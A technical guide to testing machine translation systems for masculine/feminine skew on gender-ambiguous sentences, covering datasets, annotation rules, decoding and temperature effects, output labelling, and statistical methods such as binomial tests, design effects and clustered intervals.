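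*Translate With Care* (2025) deliberately includes a second person in its test items. One Azerbaijani item introduces Pauline, who is French, and Atif, who is Pakistani, then says that "o" is compassionate and kind, where "o" could refer to either of them. Translating "o" as "she" therefore selects Pauline as well as a gender, and a system that always links the pronoun to the last person named will seem to favour that person's gender. Anyone using such items for an equal-split test would need each pair of names in both orders.

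"They" is also a problem because it can be plural. If a system interprets it as both the developer and the hairdresser needing a haircut, the Italian verb will be plural, and any adjective describing the two will probably be masculine, since Italian uses the masculine plural for mixed groups. That masculine form doesn't show which gender the system assigned to the developer, so the safest word to examine is the translation of "developer" itself.

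"They" can also refer to one non-binary person, and researchers disagree about how to treat sentences that use it. Manna and colleagues treat their sentences as having no correct gender. Hackenbuchner and colleagues included 30 sentences like "The assistant finished their work" in GENDEROUS and counted both masculine and feminine translations as wrong, reasoning that the person is either non-binary or of unknown gender. Yet they accepted the same forms for "The assistant finished the work."

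If only a neutral translation is right, every masculine or feminine form is a mistake, so an equal split between them isn't a sign of fairness. A tester who wants to use the equal split should either say that "they" means "gender unknown" or avoid the dispute over "they" by choosing sentences without a pronoun.

### Generated texts

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues wanted ambiguous texts about every kind of job. They first searched more than 250,000 random texts from WMT, a collection used in translation research, and C4, a large collection of web pages. They found usable texts for only 43 of the 436 detailed groups of jobs in the International Standard Classification of Occupations, and many of these texts were repetitive.

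So they collected the job titles in each of the 436 groups and had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several English texts for each group. The resulting dataset, GAMBIT (GAMBIT-MT in an earlier version), has 9,805 texts, about 22 per group, divided equally among short stories, brief news reports, statements, conversations and presentations. Experts with doctorates in gender studies, social policy and sociology reviewed all the texts and removed any that were not fluent or that revealed the worker's gender.

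GAMBIT covers far more jobs than a search of real texts could, and its variety makes the results less dependent on the quirks of a single template. In practice the variety made little difference, since the systems usually gave a job the same gender whatever the kind of text. This is consistent with the Hungarian finding, because a capital letter may change the gender a system chooses when it is nearly undecided about a job, even if a whole news report doesn't change a strong preference.

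The drawback is that news reports written by a language model aren't a sample of real ones. The model may put nurses in gentler stories than engineers, and the experts' check for ambiguity would not necessarily catch this. *EuroGEST* (2025), a project on gender stereotypes in language models, told annotators to ignore whether a sentence sounded more like something a man or a woman would say, and to report only whether its grammar *must* indicate one or the other. A sentence full of stereotypes can pass such a check. Claude 3.5 was also one of the systems tested on GAMBIT, so it was translating texts it had written.

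### Natural sentences

Test sentences from real writing show how a system handles the language people use. Several collections of such sentences exist, each with a slightly different purpose.

GAND (Gender-Ambiguous Natural Data) is one of the newest datasets of this kind. *Explaining GAND* (Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a set of English sentences for studying how context influences gender in translation. According to AlphaNeural's copy of the dataset's page, the sentences come from film and television subtitles and from C4, and the compilers filtered them by program and by hand to make sure that the gender of one particular person in each is completely ambiguous.

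Because GAND is meant for studying context, its sentences contain hints that a template leaves out. If a system translates "writer" as masculine in a GAND sentence, the cause could be that word or something else in the sentence. Subtitles raise a further problem because translation systems often learn from published ones. A line may be ambiguous on its own, but its translators knew from the film whether the speaker was talking about a man or a woman, and a system may have seen the line with their gendered translation.

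mGeNTE, the subject of *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), is a multilingual set for testing gender-neutral translation. It grew out of GeNTE, which the Italian research institute FBK describes as 1,500 English sentences from European Parliament speeches, paired with Italian translations. The set is balanced between sentences that call for a neutral translation and sentences that call for a gendered one. Only the first kind is any use for an equal-split test, and even there the set's own standard is a neutral output, so a perfect system would produce no masculine or feminine forms to count.

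It is easier to collect many varied sentences than to be certain that each one leaves gender open. For *GATE A Challenge Set for Gender Ambiguous Translation Examples* (2023), Microsoft asked linguists to compile about 2,000 examples per target language with different lengths, structures and vocabulary. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) supplies about 12,000 sentences from parliamentary speeches and Wikipedia, with each person labelled masculine, feminine or ambiguous. A program produced those labels, which was reasonable for training data. The project used human annotators for its test sets, and anyone testing for bias should do the same.

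### Rules for annotating ambiguity

Annotators need rules for deciding what counts as ambiguous. *ConGA* provides a detailed set and applies it to gENDer-IT, an English–Italian collection of transcribed speech. On the English side, the annotator tags each word that refers to a person as masculine (M), feminine (F) or ambiguous (A), based on the meaning of the whole sentence. In "Women have been trained to think that we are overreacting", "we" gets the F tag because it refers to the women. Words like "I", "you" and "parent" get the A tag unless something else in the sentence reveals the gender.

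Each tag also has a number that identifies the person, so A1 and A2 are two different people of unknown gender. The numbers let readers follow one person through a sentence. In translating "you're still dry, you're just being nice", a translation model made the same "you" feminine in *asciutta* ("dry") and masculine in *bravo* ("nice").

A trained linguist tagged only the Italian words that visibly mark gender. *Sensibili* ("sensitive") has the same form for men and women, so it gets no tag. A masculine form always gets an M, even where an Italian speaker might argue that it is neutral. Of the 1,559 English tags, 909 were A, though these count words, not people. Only one person did the annotation, so there is no measure of how often a second annotator would have agreed.

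An equal-split test should leave out names, however ConGA would tag them. ConGA tags names as ambiguous, except for the full names of well-known public figures whose gender can be checked, because naming customs vary and a name doesn't always match a person's pronouns. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a translation is wrong, but poor for choosing test sentences. Most people called Anna are women, so a system that uses feminine forms for every Anna is using good evidence.

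Annotators and systems should also see the same text. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that gENder-IT split longer passages into sentences and tagged each one separately. A doctor's gender may be ambiguous in one sentence and revealed by "she" in the next. If the annotator saw only the first sentence but the system gets both, the gender is labeled ambiguous when the system's input makes it clear.

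### The case for testing only stated gender

Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, prefer to measure bias with sentences that do reveal gender, because a system can then be plainly wrong. When nothing reveals a janitor's gender, masculine and feminine translations are both possible, so a critic can always defend the one the system chose. But if the source says "My nurse is a good father", translating "nurse" as feminine is an error. Renduchintala and Williams argue that such errors are "not forgivable" and make for a much clearer test.

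Their sentences combine a job title with a "trigger", a word like "father", "sister" or "she" that fixes the person's gender. A small grammar generates the combinations, up to 1,800,006 sentences in the largest version, for translation into 20 languages. They also used binding theory, the part of linguistics about what a pronoun can refer to, to rule out other readings. In "Carlotta's dog accompanies her to kindergarten", "her" is probably Carlotta, but it could be Mary if the conversation was already about Mary. By that standard, some WinoMT sentences are also ambiguous, since the "her" in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" could be a third woman.

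This approach needs no reference distribution, so testers don't have to decide whether to compare results with 50% or with labour statistics. It can also detect stereotyping, because a tester can compare how a model translates "nurse" when the nurse is a father and when the nurse is a mother. None of the models tested got more than 74% of the sentences right in any language, so there were many errors to study.

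But the imaginary translator that follows every pronoun and otherwise always chooses masculine forms would get a perfect score. Comparing the two nurses would not reveal its masculine default, because the comparison depends on the system making mistakes. As systems get better at following cues, this kind of test reveals less about what they do without one. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that models with high accuracy on stated gender did not necessarily show the uncertainty they should when gender was ambiguous. They also found that methods for reducing bias affected the two kinds of sentence independently. A tester therefore needs both sentences that state gender and sentences that leave it ambiguous.

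### Accepting or rejecting a sentence

Before a sentence goes into a test set, at least two people should check it separately for each target language. The language matters because some translations don't involve a choice of gender. Most Dutch job titles work for both men and women, and the German *Reinigungskraft* ("cleaner") is grammatically feminine even when the cleaner is a man.

The most useful check is to replace the job title with "person" and reread the sentence. This removes the gender hint that the tester wants to study and exposes any others. Sentences that mention a second person or use "they" can stay in the test, but their results should be kept separate.

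Here are the checks for two English sentences that a system will translate into Spanish.

| Check | "The assistant finished the work" | "The patient went into labour" |
|---|---|---|
| Does Spanish require a choice between two ordinary forms? | Yes, *el asistente* or *la asistente* | Yes, *el paciente* or *la paciente* |
| Does the English word for the person indicate gender? | No | No |
| Does a name, pronoun, family word or title such as "Mrs" indicate gender, here or in any text the system will see with it? | No | No |
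| Is there a second person, or a "they" with more than one reading? | No | No |
| With "person" in place of the noun, does the sentence still suggest a gender? | No, anybody can finish work | Yes, almost certainly a woman |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

A program that searched for pronouns, names and gendered titles would have accepted both.

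## Collecting and labelling the system's choices

A Spanish translation of "The assistant finished the work" uses either *el asistente* or *la asistente*, so its masculine share is 100% or 0%. A fifty-fifty split can therefore only describe a set of translations, and the result depends on how a tester collects them.

Translating many sentences once each shows what users receive. Translating one sentence repeatedly shows how much the choice of gender varies. The model's probabilities show how much more likely one gendered form is than the other. These three methods can give very different masculine shares for the same model, because of how the software turns probabilities into words.

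### From probabilities to words

A translation model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the source sentence and the translation so far. A decoding rule picks one token, and the process repeats until the translation is complete.

Suppose a model gives *el* a probability of 60% and *la* 40% as the first word of its translation of the sentence about the assistant. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so somebody who enters the sentence 100 times gets *el asistente* 100 times. With sampling, the software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so *el* comes up about 60 times. The model's probabilities are 60:40 in both cases, but greedy decoding produces a 100:0 split.

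Beam search, a common method in translation, keeps several partial translations and returns the finished one with the highest overall probability. Like greedy decoding, it is deterministic, so the same input gives the same output. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, usually stored as a logarithm. A tester can use this probability to compare two versions that differ only in gender.

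*First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) gives an example from a news sentence about "Calderon, who had led polls before election day". The German word for "who" is *der* for a man and *die* for a woman. The paper's model scored the version with *der* at −12.3 and the one with *die* at −14.6. If the scores are natural logarithms, the masculine version was about ten times as likely (e^2.3 ≈ 10) and had about 91% of the pair's combined probability. A user who saw only the top translation could not know these probabilities.

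The most likely translation can have the gender that the model gives less total probability. Suppose a model translating "author" into French gives *auteur* 45%, *auteure* 30% and *autrice* 25%. The feminine forms total 55%, but greedy decoding always picks the masculine. Anyone using probabilities therefore has to add up those of all the forms of each gender.

### Temperature and cutoffs

Most language models have a temperature setting that controls how random the sampling is. If the odds of masculine to feminine are *r* at temperature 1, they become *r*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*. The model that produces the masculine 60% of the time at temperature 1 has odds of 60/40 = 1.5. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 1.5² = 2.25, a masculine share of 69%.

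| Temperature | Masculine share if the model gives it 60% | Masculine share if the model gives it 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 96% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% |

A model that gives each gendered form a probability of exactly 50% stays at 50% at every temperature above zero. When the choice is between two words at a single step, temperature can change the size of a skew but not its direction. A tester could make a biased model look much fairer by raising the temperature.

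Temperature 1 is the natural setting for studying a model, because the sampled shares then match its probabilities. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) shows this with a language model that chose between products in a simulated market. At temperature 1, the average over 1,000 runs was nearly the same for the model's choices as for its probabilities, but the choices varied much more from run to run. This makes small samples unreliable. If the model's gender probabilities for a sentence are 60:40, the masculine share in 20 translations will typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

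Many researchers use a lower temperature. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used 0.7, on the grounds that greedy decoding would reduce a range of plausible answers to one. It also used a "top-p" of 0.9, a cutoff that keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%. Together, these settings can hide a minority form completely. If a model gives the masculine form a probability of 90%, a temperature of 0.7 raises that to 96%. The masculine form then reaches the 90% cutoff on its own, so the feminine form never appears.

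Other cutoffs have the same effect. Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew 128 translations of each sentence but set a minimum token probability of 0.2, so a feminine article with a 15% chance could not have appeared in any of them. They report that one family of models made the mechanic referred to as "they" masculine in every sample, but the feminine form could still have had a modest probability.

### When the measures disagree

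Whether decoding distorts the overall masculine share depends on how the model's preferences vary between sentences. The four invented models below each translate ten ambiguous sentences.

| Probability of the masculine form | Average probability, or expected share when sampled | Share when the system picks the likeliest form |
|---|---|---|
| 60% in all ten | 60% | 100% |
| 90% in five, 10% in five | 50% | 50% |
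| 60% in eight, 10% in two | 50% | 80% |
| 99% in five, 45% in five | 72% | 50% |

The model in the third row splits evenly on average, but its users see four masculine translations for every feminine one. The model in the last row has a considerable masculine skew that its users would not notice from the totals.

Something close to the first row happens in practice. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested "decision models", language models that choose from a list of options, by asking them who had written a child's phrase. For phrases with no hint of gender, one model gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy". Because it mildly preferred "girl" for most of these phrases, "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named either gender.

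The decoding method matters much less when a model gives one gender almost all the probability for each item. According to *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote stories with female protagonists 78.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 81.7% with greedy decoding. If the model had given women a 79% probability on every prompt, greedy decoding would have made all the protagonists women. The probabilities must therefore have differed between prompts, with some favouring men.

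*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) found that the decoding method greatly affects which pronouns a system produces. It compared beam search with sampling in German-to-English translation, at equal scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Sampling recovered 35% of the cases of "she" in the human translations, and beam search only 4%. The gap is hard to interpret because the paper equalized the scores by giving the beam-search model only a third of one pass through the training data. Its results for fully trained models are better evidence. Beam search again favoured the more common pronoun, which was masculine in English but in German was *sie*, a word that can mean "she", "they" or "you". Beam search thus favours frequent words, which produces a masculine skew where masculine words are more frequent.

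The measures can also disagree about individual items. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), which is about language models' choices rather than translation, compared one answer at temperature 0 with 20 samples at temperature 1. Across 99 pairs of prompts in each of two settings, the results correlated at only 0.47 and 0.65. Both the temperature and the number of answers changed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the disagreement. A ranking of occupations by bias could look quite different under the two methods.

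### Auditing a product and studying a model

An audit of a product should collect the translations its users get, by using the public version with its default settings, translating each sentence once, and calculating the masculine share over many sentences. If the product always picks the likeliest form, 100:0 is the correct result for the sentence about the assistant, even if the underlying model's probabilities are 60:40. Havinga likewise concludes that, for decision models, "audits should read a model as its application does".

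Products that seem deterministic may not be, and sending some requests twice can reveal this. Havinga resent 9,450 requests unchanged to a commercial model, and its top answer changed for 135 of them (1.4%). A difference of one or two sentences between two versions of such a product may come from this variation alone.

Somebody studying the model itself, perhaps to find out whether a new training method reduced its bias, needs the model's probabilities or samples at temperature 1. In greedy output, a 51% preference and a 99% preference both appear as 100%, so training could halve a skew without changing any translation. On average, the systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested gave 293 of 436 occupations the same gender in every text. The counts don't measure how strong those preferences were, though a preference that held across about 22 different texts probably wasn't narrow.

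General-purpose language models also need a prompt, and its wording can change the result. In the GENDEROUS tests, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) found that asking for alternatives led to more diverse and more neutral translations. *FairTranslate* (2025) compared a basic prompt with versions that added moral guidance, linguistic guidance or both. As the prompts became more informative, BLEU scores tended to rise for gender-inclusive forms and fall for masculine and feminine ones.

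A test of default behaviour should use a plain request that doesn't mention gender. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues told Claude to translate the text and provide only the translation. Each sentence should go into a fresh conversation, so that translating "nurse" as feminine in one answer can't influence the translation of "doctor" in the next. Testers can repeat the test with several plain prompts to see how much the wording matters, but they should report any prompt that asks for fairness or alternatives as a separate condition.

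### Finding the gender in a translation

With thousands of translations to label, most researchers use software. WinoMT's method uses a word aligner, which matches words in the source with words in the translation, and then a morphological analyser, which identifies grammatical features such as gender. In the translation "La asistente terminó el trabajo", the aligner should match "assistant" with *asistente*. That noun has the same form for men and women, so the label has to come from the article *la*. If the aligner picks *trabajo* ("work") by mistake, the software labels the assistant as masculine.

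This method's 87% agreement with native speakers is close to the speakers' agreement with each other, which Stanovsky and colleagues found was only 90%, partly because some translations were incoherent. But some of the method's errors are systematic. French and Italian shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel, which removes the clue to gender, and the Hebrew masculine and feminine words for "baker" look identical without vowel marks.

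Labelling a translation by its noun alone can give the wrong gender. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found Russian translations in which the masculine noun for "courier" came with a feminine verb. A program that reads only the noun labels the courier masculine, although the verb shows that the courier is a woman. Such a program could also label a man feminine when he is called *víctima* ("victim") in Spanish, because that noun is grammatically feminine whatever the person's gender. A good labelling method has to consider every word that agrees with the person and ignore gender that belongs only to the noun.

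The software often finds no gender. Manna and colleagues used the same kind of method for Italian and got no label for 9.4% of Llama 2's translations on the regular WinoMT set. The figure was 10.3% for TowerBase and 12.8% for TowerInstruct, two versions of Llama 2 with further training for translation. Manna and colleagues list causes including incoherent translations, translations that leave the person out, alignment errors and the limits of the analyser. Methods that look for words from a prepared list can miss even more. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such lists left at least 20% of the samples in each test set without a score, and proposes using a language model to label the translations instead.

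### Language models as labellers

A language model can use the whole sentence and doesn't need a separate aligner, but it can add details that aren't in the text. When Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list the occupations in a text, it sometimes included one that wasn't there, such as a customer service representative in a sentence about a complaint to a call centre. They therefore had it copy each job title from the text, and discarded any title they couldn't find there. They also had it define each job and compared the definition with the official classification, to catch phrases like "a master in her craft", where "master" isn't an occupation. After these checks, the model labelled each job masculine, feminine or "not clear".

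On test sets of 29,415 texts per language, this procedure got both the occupation and the gender right 98.3% of the time in French and 99.5% in Greek. Accuracy may be lower on real translations, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the test texts, following instructions to make the person masculine, feminine or non-specific. These clean examples are probably easier to label than a clumsy translation with conflicting forms.

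Neutral translations are harder to label. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* tested two language models against human labels on 1,000 machine translations, asking them to separate neutral translations from gendered ones. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time, ranging from 96% in Spanish to 89% in German and Greek, and Qwen2.5-72B was right 85% of the time. In *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) improved accuracy in all five models they tried by asking for a masculine, feminine or neutral label on each phrase about a person before a verdict on the sentence. In one Spanish example, GPT-4o correctly labelled *los ciudadanos* ("the citizens") masculine and *víctimas sacrificadas* ("sacrificed victims") neutral, even though the second phrase is grammatically feminine.

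Random labelling errors make a biased system look fairer. If a labeller swaps masculine and feminine at the same rate *e* for both genders, the measured skew from 50% is the real skew multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With *e* = 5%, a system that is 90% masculine appears to be 86% masculine. Marking every doubtful case as masculine instead makes such a system look more biased. Overall accuracy won't reveal these errors, because a labeller that marks everything as masculine is 95% accurate on output that is 95% masculine. Testers should check a sample of each label by hand and report each label's error rate.

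### What to do with unlabelled outputs

The simplest way to handle outputs without a gender label is to drop them, as Manna and colleagues do when they calculate Prior Bias. (In their accuracy scores, they count such outputs as errors.) Dropping them assumes that they have the same mix of genders as the labelled outputs, which may be false if the software recognizes masculine forms more reliably than feminine ones.

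A tester can calculate how much this assumption matters. Suppose 1,000 translations include 750 masculine, 150 feminine and 100 unlabelled ones.

| Treatment of the 100 unlabelled outputs | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 750 | 150 | 83.3% |
| Count them all as feminine | 750 | 250 | 75% |
| Count them all as masculine | 850 | 150 | 85% |
| Check by hand and find 40 masculine, 30 feminine, 30 neutral | 790 | 180 | 81.4% |

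The masculine share lies between 75% and 85%, depending on how many of the 100 unlabelled outputs are masculine. In general, with *M* masculine, *F* feminine and *U* unlabelled outputs, it lies between *M*/(*M* + *F* + *U*) and (*M* + *U*)/(*M* + *F* + *U*). The whole range here is far above 50%, so the unlabelled outputs can't change the finding of a masculine skew. With 480 masculine, 420 feminine and 100 unlabelled outputs, the range would be 48% to 58%, and the tester couldn't be sure whether the skew was masculine or feminine.

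Unlabelled outputs could more easily change comparisons between systems. Manna and colleagues found a masculine share of 85.3% for Llama 2 and 75.2% for TowerInstruct on the sentences with "they". If the unlabelled rates were the same as in the regular set, the possible ranges would be about 77% to 87% for Llama 2 and 66% to 78% for TowerInstruct. These overlap slightly, so unlabelled outputs could in principle account for the whole difference, but only if nearly all of Llama 2's were feminine and nearly all of TowerInstruct's were masculine. That is unlikely, though labelling a hundred or so by hand would be better than assuming so.

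### Recording neutral outputs

A neutral output is a successful translation, so it should be counted separately from outputs that the analyser failed to label. Piergentili and colleagues give the example "Working as a teacher makes me happy". Spanish can use *profesor* and *contento* for a man, *profesora* and *contenta* for a woman, or *docente* and *feliz* for either. An analyser that finds no gender in *docente* may return "unknown", and a tester who discards "unknown" results as failures will then discard some neutral translations.

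A translation is gendered if even one word in it marks the person's gender. In Italian, *docente* ("teacher") can refer to a man or a woman, but the masculine adjective *contento* ("happy") marks the teacher as a man. Piergentili and colleagues likewise count partly neutral sentences as gendered. An equal-split test also needs to label each gendered translation as masculine or feminine. *ConGA* separately counts the ambiguous words translated as masculine and those translated as feminine. A translation that uses both genders for the same person needs its own category.

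Counting a neutral output as half masculine and half feminine would pull the result towards an equal split, even if every gendered output were masculine. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues instead leave out the translations that kept gender ambiguous, fewer than 15% on average. This is a reasonable way to calculate the masculine share if the tester also reports how many translations were left out. A system with 750 masculine, 150 feminine and 100 neutral outputs has the same masculine share, 83.3%, as one with 75 masculine, 15 feminine and 910 neutral outputs, but users of the second system would see a tenth as many masculine forms.

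## Calculating the departure from an equal split

Suppose a system translates 200 ambiguous sentences and produces 116 masculine forms and 84 feminine ones. The masculine share is 58%, which is 8 percentage points above an equal split. Before calling the system biased, a tester has to work out how often chance alone would produce a skew at least this large if both forms were equally likely.

### The binomial test

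The binomial test compares the count with what a fair coin would give. In 200 tosses, a fair coin averages 100 heads, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.07. The system's 116 is 16 above the average, so

z = (116 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 2.26

If you flip a fair coin 200 times, the number of heads will be at least this far from 100, in either direction, about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). Most researchers treat a probability below 5% as statistically significant, so on this test the system's departure from an equal split is significant.

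The test should cover both directions, because a system can also favor feminine pronouns. Prates and colleagues used one-sided tests, each of which can detect an excess in only one direction. For healthcare jobs in Finnish, their test for an excess of masculine pronouns gave a p-value of 1.0, which on its own would seem to show no bias. Their test in the opposite direction showed that feminine pronouns were significantly more common than masculine ones.

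A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the skew might be. For 116 out of 200, the 95% interval for the masculine share runs from about 51% to 65%, so the system could have almost no skew or a heavy one.

The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests of language models and found that with 100 items, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when every answer is the same. If a system translates 20 sentences about mechanics and makes all 20 masculine, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, showing no uncertainty despite the small sample. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent items, runs from 84% to 100%. SciPy, a free Python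 library, calculates it along with the exact binomial test.

### How many sentences

A test can easily miss a real skew if it has too few sentences. The usual goal is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the skew is real. For a true masculine share *p* and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent sentences required is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

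| True split | Independent sentences needed |
|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 |
| 60:40 | 194 |
| 55:45 | about 780 |
| 52:48 | about 4,900 |

Detecting a skew half as large takes roughly four times as many sentences. With 200 sentences, a tester would miss a true 55:45 split about seven times in ten.

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a system splits evenly between masculine and feminine forms. A tester can show this better by deciding in advance how much skew is tolerable, then checking that the whole interval lies inside that range. With exactly 500 masculine forms in 1,000 independent sentences, the interval is 47% to 53%, which would satisfy a tester who tolerates five points either way. In a very large test, it is easier to make the opposite mistake of treating a significant skew as an important one. A count of 5,100 in 10,000 is significant (p ≈ 0.046), but a one-point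 skew hardly matters.

### Ten texts about the same job

All of these figures are calculated as if the sentences were independent, but they rarely are. Suppose the 200 sentences cover 20 jobs, with ten sentences for each. If a system translates the plumber as a man in the first sentence, it will probably do so in the other nine, so those nine add little information.

The within-job correlation, usually written ρ, measures this. It is 0 if the texts about a job are no more alike than texts about different jobs, and 1 if a system always gives a job the same gender. With *m* texts per job, the design effect is

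DE = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of sentences by DE gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sentences that would be equally informative. With ten texts per job and a correlation of 0.9, DE is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, so the 200 sentences are equivalent to about 22 independent ones. z falls from 2.26 to 0.75 and p rises to about 0.45, so the result is no longer significant. The interval widens to roughly 38% to 76%.

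A correlation of 0.9 would be very high in most fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations within groups of students between 0 and 0.20, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. Translation systems are much more consistent than students. A correlation of 0.9 arises if a system uses the masculine 97 or 98 times in 100 for half the jobs, and the feminine equally often for the other half. In tests by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, the systems used one gender in more than 80% of the texts for an average of 374 of the 436 occupations.

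Writing more texts about the same jobs hardly helps. With 20 jobs and a correlation of 0.9 between texts about the same job, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20 / 0.9 ≈ 22, even with a thousand texts per job. Two hundred jobs with one text each would give an effective sample size of 200. A tester with a fixed budget can therefore measure overall skew more precisely by adding jobs than by adding texts per job.

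The same applies to sampling one sentence repeatedly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to a question as if they were answers to separate questions, and recommends averaging them first. In one of Miller's examples, where the probability of each answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, taking four samples per question halves the variance of the overall average, but no number of samples can reduce it by more than two thirds. Reading the model's probabilities directly achieves the full two-thirds reduction without repeated sampling.

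### Which jobs the result is about

Miller treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions. Chance therefore affects the result through the choice of questions, even if a deterministic system gives the same 116 masculine forms every time. For an equal-split test, the larger set is all the jobs and sentences that the tester could have used.

If the tester only wants to know about these 20 jobs, the choice of jobs adds no uncertainty, and the interval only has to allow for how the system would translate other texts about them. With a correlation of 0.9, that interval is about 56% to 60%, which excludes an equal split. The 116 forms are therefore strong evidence that the system favours men across these 20 jobs, but almost no evidence that it does so across jobs in general. Most published claims are about jobs in general, or about "the system", and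 so need the wider interval.

To get that interval, a tester can resample by job. A program draws 20 jobs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, keeps all ten texts for each job it draws, and calculates the masculine share. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a Python library that does this from a table of results. Miller prefers a formula, the clustered standard error, which accounts for answers in the same group deviating from the average together. On one reading-comprehension test, it was about three times as large as the ordinary standard error.

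Bowyer and colleagues found that both methods give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups, and 20 jobs is few. They recommend a beta-binomial model, which gives a range of plausible values for the overall share. The model assumes that each job has its own masculine probability, that these probabilities all follow the same bell-shaped, flat or U-shaped curve, and that each of the ten texts about a job is independently masculine with that job's probability. In their simulations of grouped questions, it was the only method whose intervals had the stated accuracy at every sample size. The choice of method matters much less with several hundred jobs.

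### Testing each job and comparing systems

Testing each job separately can produce false alarms. If a system chose the gender in each text by a fair coin flip, a test of 20 jobs with ten texts each would have about a 35% chance of at least one job splitting 9:1 or 10:0. Each such split has a p-value of about 0.02 or less on its own.

Holm's correction deals with this by comparing the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The correction is strict when there are only ten texts per job. A 10:0 split has a p-value of 0.002 and passes, but a 9:1 split has a p-value of 0.02 and fails unless nearly every other job has already passed. A study therefore needs many texts per job to draw conclusions about individual jobs, and many jobs to draw conclusions about overall skew.

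Two systems can be compared more precisely when they translate the same sentences. Suppose each of 200 sentences is about a different job, and system A has a masculine share of 58% and system B 52%. A test that treats the two sets of translations as unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.23. But the systems may agree on 172 sentences, with A alone choosing the masculine in 20 and B alone in eight. A paired test uses only the 28 sentences where they disagree, and comparing the 20:8 split with an equal one gives a p-value of about 0.04.

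Rankings of many systems also need a correction for the number of comparisons. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions, far more than bias tests usually have. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

### Skew and spread

Even a precise estimate of the overall share can be misleading. If a system reaches 50% by making every mechanic a man and every librarian a woman, the binomial test will not detect the bias. Calculating the masculine share separately for each job and measuring how far each share is from one half will reveal it.

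Let *p*ᵢ be the masculine share for job *i*, and let *p̄* be the average of these shares, with every job counting equally. The distance of one job from an equal split has two parts:

*p*ᵢ − ½ = (*p̄* − ½) + (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*p*ᵢ − ½)² = (*p̄* − ½)² + 2(*p̄* − ½)(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) + (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

Now average over all the jobs. The middle term disappears, because jobs above the average exactly cancel those below it. That leaves

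mean of (*p*ᵢ − ½)² = (*p̄* − ½)² + variance of *p*ᵢ

The first term on the right is the skew squared. The second is the spread, measured here as a variance. The left side is the total departure from an equal split, measured job by job. It is zero only if every job is at 50%.

Four imaginary systems, each tested on ten jobs, show how this works.

| System | Masculine share | Skew squared | Spread | Total departure |
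|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every job 50:50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five jobs always masculine, five always feminine | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All ten jobs always masculine | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Eight jobs always masculine, two always feminine | 80% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The first two systems have the same masculine share but differ in every other figure. The last three all have a total of 0.25, the maximum, which a system reaches whenever it gives each job only one gender. The total therefore measures how one-sided the choices are, and its two parts show whether this reflects a general preference for men, a division of jobs between men and women, or both.

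The calculation needs several texts per job. With only one, each job's share, *p*ᵢ, is either 0% or 100%, so even a system that picks genders by coin flip gets the maximum total of 0.25. With ten texts per job, the same system shows a spread of about 0.025 by chance. A tester can remove most of this noise by calculating *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/(*m* − 1) for each job, where *m* is the number of texts per job, and subtracting the average of these values from the measured spread.

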